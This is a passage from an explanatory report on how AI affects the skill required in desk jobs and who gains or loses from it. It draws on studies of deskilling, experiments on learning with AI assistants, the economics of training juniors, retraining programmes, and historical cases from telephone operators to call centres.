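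Occupations vary widely around these averages. Changes in expertise alone account for less than 4 percent of the variation in pay growth between occupations, and little more than 2 percent of the variation in employment growth. The measure is also crude. Managers score oddly low because their job descriptions are full of vague phrases such as "prepare plans". But Autor and Thompson also ran a test that comes closer to showing cause and effect. Routine tasks made up 66 percent of the tasks that occupations lost and only 17 percent of those they gained, so the researchers calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks had vanished in 1977. This predicted fairly well which occupations' pay would rise or fall relative to others.

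The explanation for falling employment is less convincing than the explanation for rising employment. If a machine removes a job's expert tasks, people who couldn't do them can now enter. But if it removes the easy tasks, the hardest task is the same as before, so anyone who could do the whole job is still qualified. Perhaps some accounting clerks had mostly done the easy entries and left the hard cases to colleagues. Or perhaps companies didn't want more bookkeeping, so they needed fewer clerks once each clerk became more productive. Autor and Thompson concede in a footnote that this second explanation is plausible, but their model rules it out by assuming that the elasticity of demand is above 1. The difference matters to the clerks because training could help if they lacked expertise, but not if there was too little work.

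On this measure, expertise rose in ten of twelve broad occupational groups, so computers didn't deskill office work as a whole. It rose most in clerical and administrative jobs, though only by about 0.12 standard deviations over the whole period, and those jobs' share of employment fell.

### Why a deskilled job can gain workers

A job can be deskilled without its workers becoming unemployed. The inventory clerks' job came to require much less expertise, yet nearly a million people joined it. Someone who had been an inventory clerk all along may have lost pay and standing without ever being unemployed. The accounting clerks had the opposite experience. Their occupation lost half a million jobs, but those who stayed did well.

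The growth of warehousing and online shopping must explain part of the rise in inventory clerks, since easier entry doesn't create a need for three times as much stock-taking. The effect on skill can also reverse. *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson's essay for a Stanford collection, suggests that software first removed the thinking from Amazon's warehouse jobs, and that robots may now remove the simple physical tasks. There would then be fewer jobs, but they would be more technical and better paid.

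Desk workers may not follow the same path as the inventory clerks. When software took over the expert part of stock-keeping, people were left with physical work that computers couldn't do. If AI takes over the expert part of a desk job, the remaining tasks may be typing in the facts, passing on the result and filing it. Almost anyone can do those tasks, but so can AI. A desk job may therefore be deskilled only briefly before it disappears.

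Autor and Thompson found four occupations, including telephone operators and operators of office machines, where employment had already collapsed in a way their model couldn't account for. The model assumes that every job contains some simple human tasks that no machine can do, an assumption that evidently soon stopped holding for telephone operators.

### Experiments on who gains from AI

The belief that AI brings weaker workers closer to stronger ones comes largely from two experiments with early models. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs, and gave some of them ChatGPT. It cut the time they took by 40 percent and raised the quality of their work by 18 percent. People who had done badly on an initial task improved the most. Crowston and Bolici add that participants seem to have used ChatGPT's text with little or no editing.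 That would make their scores more alike whatever their abilities, because the same program wrote most of the answers.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies or useful documents during chats with customers. Agents resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced and skilled hardly improved. The researchers think the assistant's suggestions were based on what the best agents do and helped the others work the same way.

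In another early experiment, which Crowston and Bolici describe, people with no programming background used a model from the GPT-3 family to copy a web page. Nearly all of them finished about as fast as professional programmers with the same tool. The researchers said that employers could now fill such jobs with less skilled people at lower pay.

These earlier findings come from models several generations behind today's, but some later experiments point the same way. In a 2025 study of 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that employees who rarely worked on new products could, with AI, do about as well as teams that included someone who regularly did. Guillermo Cruces and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on whether AI narrows the productivity gap between more and less educated people, and *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*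 (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) cites it among the evidence that less skilled people gain more.

Evidence from software suggests instead that AI helps experienced workers more. In a January 2026 paper in *Science*, Simone Daniotti and colleagues examined code from about 160,000 developers on GitHub. They estimated that AI had raised output by 3.6 percent, but the gains went to experienced developers, and those early in their careers showed no significant benefit. The data stopped at the end of 2024, before coding agents were common. In late 2025 the economist Suproteem Sarkar studied users of the coding tool Cursor and found that more experienced workers accepted agents' code more often. Neither study was a randomised experiment, and both measured the quantity of code rather than its quality. But they followed people doing their real jobs, whereas Noy and Zhang tested short, self-contained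 tasks.

Experts also gained most in some older cases. Crowston and Bolici describe an experiment at a company selling credit cards by telephone. An AI system made the first call to find out who might be interested, and human agents then took over. With the dull part gone, success depended on answering unexpected questions, which the best agents did well and the worst did not. The top agents were 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the bottom ones. When a hospital AI system suggested codes for medical records, the people with the most experience of the task gained most, even though the AI was trained to do that task.

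Differences between tasks explain much of this disagreement. Crowston and Bolici expect AI to even out performance among workers when the system supplies the prompt, anyone can judge the answer, and the answer needs little editing. The support agents' assistant fits that description. Experts benefit more when the user has to set up the problem, find what is wrong with the result and fix it, as a senior programmer does when directing an agent.

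Better models don't consistently raise or lower the skill that jobs require. When agents can take on a whole project, people who know how to describe one and can tell when it has gone wrong have an advantage. But as agents make fewer mistakes, experts have less to fix, and novices may catch up again. Autor and Thompson recall that teams of people and computers once beat either alone at chess, until the computers improved and the human partner became useless. If novices perform as well as experts because nobody can improve on the AI's answer, employers don't need the novices either.

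Even if AI greatly narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers on one task, that doesn't prove the job needs less skill. A lawyer and a trainee may write equally good letters with AI, and the firm may still need the lawyer for the work that follows.

### What happens to pay when tasks become simpler

Althoff and Reichardt estimate how levelling would affect pay across the American economy. Besides automating a task or making everyone faster at it, AI can lower the skill a person needs to do it, which they call simplification.

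Their model gives each worker a level in five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal) and each task a required level, on a scale from 1 to 7. A worker who falls short is less productive, and the loss grows faster than the shortfall. From the careers of Americans whom a survey has followed since 1979, they estimate that someone *d* levels short in one skill produces

exp(−0.044 × *d*²)

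times as much as an otherwise identical worker for whom the task was easy enough. The table shows what happens if AI lowers the required level by one.

| Levels short before AI | Productivity before | Productivity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| 2 | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 3 | 67% | 84% | 25% |

The fully qualified worker gains nothing and now faces competition from people who used to be much less productive.

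To predict AI's effects, researchers asked several language models how far AI would speed up, automate or simplify each of 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, the most common change in required skill was a drop of one level. Average wages in that scenario eventually rise by 28 percent, and the gains go mostly to the low-paid, while the best-paid 1 percent gain almost nothing. The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24 percent, or by 33 percent with rapid progress.

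Simplification causes nearly all of that narrowing. Without it, inequality would rise slightly. But simplification also reduces average wages by about 3 percent, because people in easier jobs learn less at work. Average wages still rise overall, mostly because AI makes everyone faster.

Verbal skill loses the most value in the model, while manual and mathematical skill keep more of theirs, so people who studied law, politics or philosophy would fare worse than engineers. Total pay for office and administrative work falls. As with the two kinds of clerk, the jobs that gain the most workers are often those where relative pay falls the most.

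Radiologists are a useful test case because a famous 2016 prediction held that AI would soon make their job obsolete. From then until 2024, employment of radiologists grew by 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for all workers. Their pay grew by 30 percent, while pay for all workers grew by 37 percent. Simplifying the job would produce this combination of faster job growth and slower pay growth. An ageing population that needs more scans could explain the extra jobs equally well, but it would not explain the slower pay growth as easily.

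The model's exact percentages deserve little weight because its inputs are language models' guesses about future AI. The results also depend on how easily people can start using AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add a cost of adoption, which they estimate to be higher for less educated workers, the ratio between high and low wages still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent instead of 28 percent. The model also assumes that everyone who leaves one occupation finds work in another, so it can be used to estimate what displaced office workers might earn in new jobs, but not whether they would find those jobs.

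### What job adverts ask for

If AI is simplifying jobs, employers should be asking for less expertise. Althoff and Reichardt tested this on a sample of American job adverts collected by the data company Revelio Labs, using a vocabulary measure like the one in *Expertise*. Before 2022, occupations that they expected AI to simplify showed no unusual trend. After ChatGPT's release, the expertise in those occupations' adverts fell at an increasing rate. By early 2026, an occupation one standard deviation higher on predicted simplification had fallen about 0.4 standard deviations behind on expertise. Technical keywords and mentions of skills also became rarer.

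The timing fits, and this is the most direct evidence that AI is already lowering the skill that desk jobs require. But the fall is suspiciously large. Clerical work changed by only about 0.12 standard deviations in four decades of computerisation, although the two scales may not be strictly comparable. Recruiters also started using chatbots to write job adverts at the same time, which could change the wording without changing the jobs. Technology companies cut hiring after 2022 as well, which may have changed the mix of jobs they advertised.

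Formal qualifications are less sensitive to wording. The consultancy PwC reported in 2025 that the share of adverts requiring a degree fell between 2019 and 2024, from 66 to 59 percent in jobs where it expected AI mainly to help people, and from 53 to 44 percent in jobs where it expected AI mainly to automate tasks. Some employers were dropping degree requirements before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole reason. PwC also found that the skills employers want were changing faster in jobs exposed to AI than in others. If an employer stops asking for a degree and starts asking for experience with AI agents, it isn't obvious whether the job has become easier or harder to get.

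On balance, the adverts therefore suggest that skill requirements are falling, but they cover only the posts that employers still want to fill. If a company stops advertising for junior analysts and keeps advertising for senior ones, the average skill required in its adverts will rise even if neither job has changed.

### Who gains when more people can do expert work

Autor has been hopeful about one kind of deskilling. He thinks AI could let people without elite training do some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and software engineers. Autor and Thompson give the example of diagnosis. If AI can help nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, diagnose complex conditions, a rural clinic that can't attract a specialist could still offer good care. The nurse practitioners would do more valuable work and might earn more, and patients would wait less and pay less.

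An obvious objection is that doctors would earn less. Autor and Thompson accept this, and compare it to what Uber did to taxi drivers. Some of a doctor's pay rewards long training, and some comes from rules that keep other people out. Losing the pay that comes from those rules may be no great injustice, but losing the reward for training is harder on someone who has spent ten years and a great deal of money acquiring expertise that AI then makes common. It would also give students less reason to start training.

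This is close to Taylor's defence of scientific management, with the nurse in place of the labourer and the doctor in place of the machinist. Taylor promised that the machinist would move up too, but Autor and Thompson make no such promise. They say that new kinds of expertise usually benefit different people from those whose expertise has become obsolete, and that working-class living standards took five decades to begin rising in the Industrial Revolution.

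On these figures, wider access to inventory work brought substantially more pay to inventory clerks as a group. Their employment multiplied by their average hourly pay was about 2.4 times as high in 2018 as in 1980, while the same measure for accounting clerks fell by about 5 percent. Whether that counts as success depends on what the new inventory clerks would otherwise have done. A job at $12.43 an hour is a gain for someone who would have been unemployed or worse paid, but the clerk who used to earn $14.30 is worse off.

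In medicine and law, AI's effect on the skill that jobs require will depend largely on regulation, because AI can't open work to more people if only licensed professionals may do it. Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to resist letting nurse practitioners take on more tasks.

Nurse practitioners also have an advantage over many desk workers, because somebody still has to examine the patient. A paralegal who uses AI to give advice that once required a lawyer has no such advantage. If the AI is good enough to make the paralegal's advice reliable, many clients could ask it themselves, and their wider access to legal advice would not create work for the paralegal.

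## Whether people lose skills or gain them when AI does part of the work

People can gradually lose their expertise even when their job requires as much of it as ever. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied people supervising automatic machinery, explained why in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they regard human operators as unreliable. The operators keep the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate, and they must also take over when the machine fails.

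Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move an industrial process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Someone who has only watched the controls for years may handle them like a beginner, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong. The first people to supervise an automatic plant had usually run it by hand, so the problem could stay hidden until they retired.

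The same could happen to a lawyer who stops drafting contracts and handles only the ones AI gets wrong. On Autor and Thompson's account, this lawyer should earn more, because AI has taken over the easy tasks and left the expert ones. But people's expertise is a given in their model. If lawyers stay good at hard contracts by drafting easy ones, automation may slowly erode the expertise that the remaining work requires.

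When AI does part of the work, experts may lose skills and beginners may never develop them, but AI may also help people learn new ones. To find out which is happening, researchers have to test what people can do without AI. Many studies instead measure the work people produce with AI, or ask them how hard they thought, and neither shows whether their skills have changed.

### Experts who stop practising

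The most direct evidence on experts comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

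This measures ability without the tool, on real patients. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a very short time for doctors to lose a skill they built over thousands of procedures. Perhaps they had got used to waiting for the AI's marks and looked less carefully without them. That would be just as bad for patients, but easier to reverse.

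A Norwegian trial gives this milder reading some support. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
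|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unassisted procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may be temporary.

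The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill, however. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention. People who don't rely on a tool are unlikely to lose a skill by using it.

Comparable tests of experienced desk workers are scarce. People often cite a 2025 survey instead, in which Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of using generative AI at work. Across 936 examples, people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in themselves reported more. Because the survey measured only self-reported effort, it can't show whether anyone had become worse at thinking.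 Someone who thinks less about a routine email may be saving the effort for something harder. But the results do suggest that people make the least effort on tasks where they trust AI most, which is where one would expect skills to fade first.

### Beginners who never learn

The evidence on learning is better, because researchers can run a randomised trial in an afternoon. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

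In Anthropic's study, the programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The participants were new to Trio, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

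How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. The table covers 24 of the 26 people who had it.

| How they used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
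| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as those who worked without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33 percent. The programmers chose these habits themselves, and a curious programmer may both ask more questions and learn more from any method, so the scores don't prove that AI does no harm to people who use it to understand things.

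Two later experiments with students found a similar gap between doing the work and understanding it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 students three C programming exercises, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users scored 89 percent on the exercises, compared with 69 percent for the others. They then scored 41 percent on questions about the exercises, compared with 53 percent for the others, and two days later the scores were 39 and 52 percent. The ChatGPT users hadn't forgotten any faster than the others, so they must have taken in less to begin with. However, some of the questions were about details of that particular code, which the students had little need to remember.

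In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users' games met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. They then did slightly better than the others at adding features without the agent, apparently because they started from better code. With the agent, weaker programmers produced code as accurate as that of stronger programmers but understood less of it, a gap that an employer judging only their output would have missed.

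Not every experiment finds harm. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier one in which beginners learning Python did better work with AI and retained about as much as those without it, even a week later. None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether a junior who uses AI every day for three years becomes a worse programmer.

Some of the apparent loss of skill may be a loss of effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had adults solve fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5, and then took the AI away without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for the rest. Hardly anyone forgets how to do fractions in 15 minutes, so the AI users probably tried less hard. In the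 first experiment, AI users also skipped more problems. Participants' pay didn't depend on getting the answers right, so they lost nothing by giving up, which is rarely true at work.

Here too, the harm was mainly among people who asked the AI for answers. Of the AI users, 61 percent said they had mostly asked for solutions, and they got 65 percent of the final problems right. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications got 76 percent right. Like the Trio programmers, these people chose how to use the AI.

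### Using AI to learn something new

If ready-made answers cause the harm, an AI that doesn't give them should cause less harm. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version of GPT-4 that acted as a tutor partly prevented this.

*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 54 people learning to program to an ordinary chatbot, an AI teacher that would not give complete solutions, or an AI with the same restriction and a workbench for writing and running code. The group with the workbench improved most, whether they started out knowing a little or a lot. But each group had fewer than 20 people. All three also used AI, so the trial is evidence about which kind of AI teaches better, not about whether any of them beats a textbook or a human teacher.

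Even good AI teaching tools don't work everywhere. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) tested the same kind of AI-made teaching aid at two universities. Students at Delft did better right after using it, but students in Toronto showed no overall benefit.

Evidence from workplaces is scarcer and more mixed. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer support agents who sometimes lost their AI assistant during software outages. Agents who had used it for some time still handled chats faster during outages than before they had it, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions. By contrast, Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not after they lost access to it. The support agents may have retained more because they decided whether to send suggested replies and saw how customers reacted dozens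 of times a day, while a consultant who pastes in working code gets much less practice at judging it.

Workers can also use AI to learn how to use AI. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), 15 professional developers spent up to an hour with an AI tutor that asked them questions about their instructions to a coding model, and they wrote better instructions afterwards. The study didn't compare the tutor with other training. The skill may also not stay valuable for long, since newer models need less careful instructions.

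AI can therefore build skill when people still do the part of the task that teaches them, but it is less certain that they will do that part at work. Most people in the fraction experiment asked for answers even though they were under no time pressure, and a junior employee with a deadline has a much stronger reason to ask for them.

### Why firms train juniors

Juniors can learn at work only if a firm hires them. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for training in skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the person as soon as the training is over. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, employers get around this by having juniors do useful work while they learn, which covers the cost of their training. A law firm, for example, can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour.

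Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, model what happens when AI takes over that work. In the 2025 version of their model, the result depends on the ratio of what a fully trained person produces with AI to what AI produces alone. If this ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter, and further improvements in AI could end it.

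A simplified version shows where e comes from. Let an expert's yearly output be 1 and the interest rate r. A trainee works unpaid for T years while the firm gradually passes on its knowledge, and can leave at any time to earn the value of what they can already produce. If the firm teaches too quickly, the trainee gains by leaving early. The most the trainee can be able to produce at time t, and still want to stay, is

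x(t) = e^(−r(T − t)).

The firm keeps this output until the training ends. Its total value to the firm at the start is

T × e^(−rT),

which is highest when T = 1/r. The trainee's output at the start is then e^(−1), or about 37 percent of an expert's. If AI produces less than 37 percent of what an expert does, the trainee is more useful than AI from the first day and the arrangement survives. If AI produces half as much as an expert, the firm has to bring the trainee up to that level before getting any work worth having in return. It then has less knowledge left to exchange for later work.

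Better AI can move the ratio in either direction. Suppose AI alone does work worth $40,000 a year and an expert using it does work worth $200,000, a ratio of 5. If the output of AI alone then rises to $100,000 and the expert's to $250,000, the ratio falls to 2.5. The expert is more productive, but the firm has less reason to train a new one.

This explains how the shortage that Catalini and colleagues call the Missing Junior Loop could happen even if every firm foresees it. Each firm wants to be able to hire experienced people in ten years but would prefer that another firm train them. Kellogg Insight (2026) cites research showing that entry-level hiring has already declined in the most exposed occupations, though lost training isn't the only possible cause or consequence of that decline.

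### Other ways to train people

In the model, trainees can compensate employers for their training only by working. In practice, someone else can fund it. The US government already gives hospitals money to train junior doctors, and it could do the same for other professions. Trainees could also accept lower wages or agree to stay for several years, although both would be hard on people from poorer families.

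Firms can redesign the training as well. In *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, Beane argues that it is not too late to preserve learning through apprenticeship. In earlier research, he found that surgeons operating through a robot no longer needed a trainee's hands, so many trainees mostly watched. A few became good anyway by finding extra practice on their own. A hospital could give every trainee that practice, as airlines do for pilots with flight simulators, but it would have to pay for practice time that used to be part of the work.

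AI might even improve early training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so the difference could easily be due to the individuals rather than their training.

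Some lost skills are no longer needed. Few accountants today can add a long column of figures as fast as their predecessors could, but it hardly matters, because calculators almost never make mistakes. Bainbridge's argument suggests that a skill is still worth keeping if a person has to take over when the machine fails or judge whether its work is right. Finding errors in code is still such a skill at companies where people answer for what AI writes. If coding agents become as dependable as calculators, the Trio programmers will have lost little of practical value, but there may be less reason to employ them.

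### Retraining after losing a job

People who lose a desk job are often told to learn new skills. If retraining works, it weakens the premise that displaced people won't find other work.

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, which funds training for unemployed and low-paid people in the United States. It compares people who received training with similar people who received only help with their job search. Among those from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by about $3,000 a quarter in 2022 to 2024. Most of the gain came from moving to less exposed occupations.

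In an earlier version of the study, Hyman and colleagues estimated that exposed workers who trained for jobs involving more AI gained roughly $1,040 a quarter in earnings on average, 29 percent less than those who trained for other jobs. But the data ended in 2023, when few courses could have taught people much about chatbots or agents.

These gains are large for people who had been earning about $40,000 a year, but they probably overstate how much training would help a typical displaced worker. The people who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who only want help finding a job, and matching them on age, education and past earnings can't fully correct for that. The returns were also highest when employers were short of staff. If AI put millions of people out of work at once, employers could choose among many experienced applicants and would have less reason to hire someone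 newly trained.

The trainees were also not typical of all exposed workers. Harvard Gazette (2025) lists customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks among their most common exposed occupations. A clerk who becomes a nursing assistant may earn about as much as before, but a lawyer who does so takes a large pay cut, and the study has little evidence about people in the lawyer's position.

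Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, are more pessimistic about the same programme. They analysed about 23 million records and found that 27 percent of participants went back to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Few moved to less routine work. Only about 5 percent of these participants received any retraining, so the findings don't necessarily contradict Hyman's. The rest mostly had help finding a job, so it is unsurprising that many found one like their last. Jacobs and Canedy also measured how routine a job is, which is different from its exposure to AI.

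They found the best results among people who trained with an employer, especially apprentices. Apprenticeships made up just 2 percent of the programme's training in 2023–24. If AI does a trainee's work, firms may stop offering the kind of training that seems to help displaced workers most. Jacobs and Canedy also note that older randomised trials of American training programmes found no significant improvement in employment or earnings, another reason to be cautious about the $3,000.

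The programme is also small, giving about 200,000 people a year a training voucher at a cost of about $2,500 each. If a tenth of the roughly 37 million Americans in the most exposed occupations lost their jobs in one year, they would need about 3.7 million vouchers, more than 18 times as many as the programme provides.

### Who could move to other work

Many workers exposed to AI could manage a change of job without a public programme. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scores 356 occupations, covering nearly 96 percent of American workers, on how well workers in each could cope with losing their job. The score reflects their savings and age, how many jobs are nearby, and how easily their skills transfer to other work.

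Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million, or 71 percent, work in occupations with an above-average capacity to adapt. That fits the earlier finding that exposure rises with pay and education. A well-paid financial analyst in a large city, for example, usually has savings and many potential employers.

Another 6.1 million are much less able to adapt to losing their jobs. They mostly do clerical and administrative work, and 86 percent are women (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*). Some are near retirement, have little money to live on while they search or retrain, or live where there are few other jobs. The scores are averages for whole occupations, so they don't capture differences between workers, such as financial analysts with no savings and secretaries with plenty.

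Savings help someone get through a year without work, but they don't create a job at the end of it. Transferable skills are valuable only if the jobs they transfer to still exist, and Amodei warns that AI will affect many of those jobs too.

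## Which occupations have lost work so far

If AI is going to displace desk workers on the scale Amodei describes, some occupations should already be shrinking. A few are, but an occupation can also shrink because interest rates rise, companies move work abroad or an older technology catches on. The effects of past automation are easier to judge, because we know what the machines did and, in one case, what happened to the people they displaced.

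### Telephone operators and typists

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a board. Their work grew faster than the number of customers, because each new subscriber was another person everyone else could call. So AT&T, the dominant telephone company, began installing mechanical switches that let callers dial numbers themselves. By 1940, these switches served more than half of the American network.

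Cities switched to dial telephones at different times, sometimes for no obvious reason. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to estimate the effect on jobs. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost immediately. These jobs made up only about 2 percent of young women's employment, but turnover was high, so many more young women lost a possible first job.

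Feigenbaum and Gross tracked individual operators by matching census records to family trees, which let them follow women who changed their names when they married. Ten years later, women who had been operators in a city that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those in cities that hadn't. Among those over 25 at the start, the share with any job was about 7 points lower. Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a worse-paid occupation. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 51 had work a year later, 18 of them back at the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

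The next generation did much better, and young women who started work after a city had switched were as likely to have a job as those before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about the same, while others went into food service, which paid less. Much of the new secretarial work was in industries that hadn't previously employed secretaries. New jobs replaced fewer of the lost ones where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

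The young women found other work, but some of the older operators did not. The young women could become typists because the dial telephone didn't affect typing. A language model affects both answering calls and writing letters, which supports Amodei's claim that this time the jobs displaced workers might move to are exposed too.

Typing jobs later declined as well. The United States had about a million typists and word-processor operators in 1986 and fewer than 50,000 by the early 2020s. Managers had begun typing their own letters on personal computers. The 95 percent fall was spread over nearly four decades, at about 8 percent a year, so employers could manage much of it by not replacing typists who left or retired. The number of accounting clerks fell even more slowly.

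### Bank tellers

Economists who doubt that automation destroys jobs often cite bank tellers. The number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, even though banks were widely installing cash machines.

The usual explanation, from Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015), is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Together, these changes imply about 7 percent fewer tellers in urban branches (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). The extra branches therefore explain why cash machines didn't eliminate tellers' jobs, but not why the total grew. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) adds that many states were relaxing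 their limits on branches at the time, so cash machines weren't the only reason for the new branches. Tellers' work also changed, from handing out cash to solving customers' problems.

The number of tellers then fell 43 percent, from 600,000 in 2010 to 339,200 in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, which projects another 13 percent fall by 2035. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports a drop of nearly 30 percent since 2010, presumably from a different starting count, and finds that job adverts for tellers fell by almost two thirds.

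Generative AI had little to do with the fall in teller jobs, since most of the fall came before it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics mainly blames online banking and depositing cheques by phone, which have reduced the number of branches. Cash machines had taken over one of the teller's tasks, but customers still came to the branch for the rest. Once they could bank by phone, many had no reason to come. Someone studying tellers in 2005 would have concluded that automation was harmless to them, so growing employment in the first few years of generative AI isn't much reassurance.

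### Call centres

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter between 2009 and 2026. The most recent of these declines was the steepest.

The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Timing alone is weak evidence, but Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Both grew together before ChatGPT, but afterwards call centres stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. A general slump in office hiring would have affected both, so the cause is probably specific to call centres, and AI is the obvious candidate. The call-centre operator TP aims to save €150 to 170 million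 a year through a programme of AI and other cost cuts.

Few of the people who leave move into better-paid occupations. In the middle-income countries, 10.8 percent of those who change jobs go into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money, just as many of the telephone operators found other work on worse terms.

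The call-centre industry is growing in the Philippines, one of the main destinations for outsourced calls. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that contact centres and related services there added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of about 3.7 percent, to reach 1.68 million. Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026) shows that this total comes from the industry's own association. It includes back-office workers as well as those who handle phone calls.

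Both figures can be right, because a company can cut costs by buying a chatbot, moving the work to Manila, or both, so employment can grow in the Philippines while the world total falls. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes offshore call-centre employment as still rising fast. The Straits Times points out, however, that hiring might have been stronger without AI. The industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million across all outsourced services, though the old target would have required growth of almost 10 percent a year. Proposed American restrictions on offshoring may also discourage clients from expanding in the Philippines.

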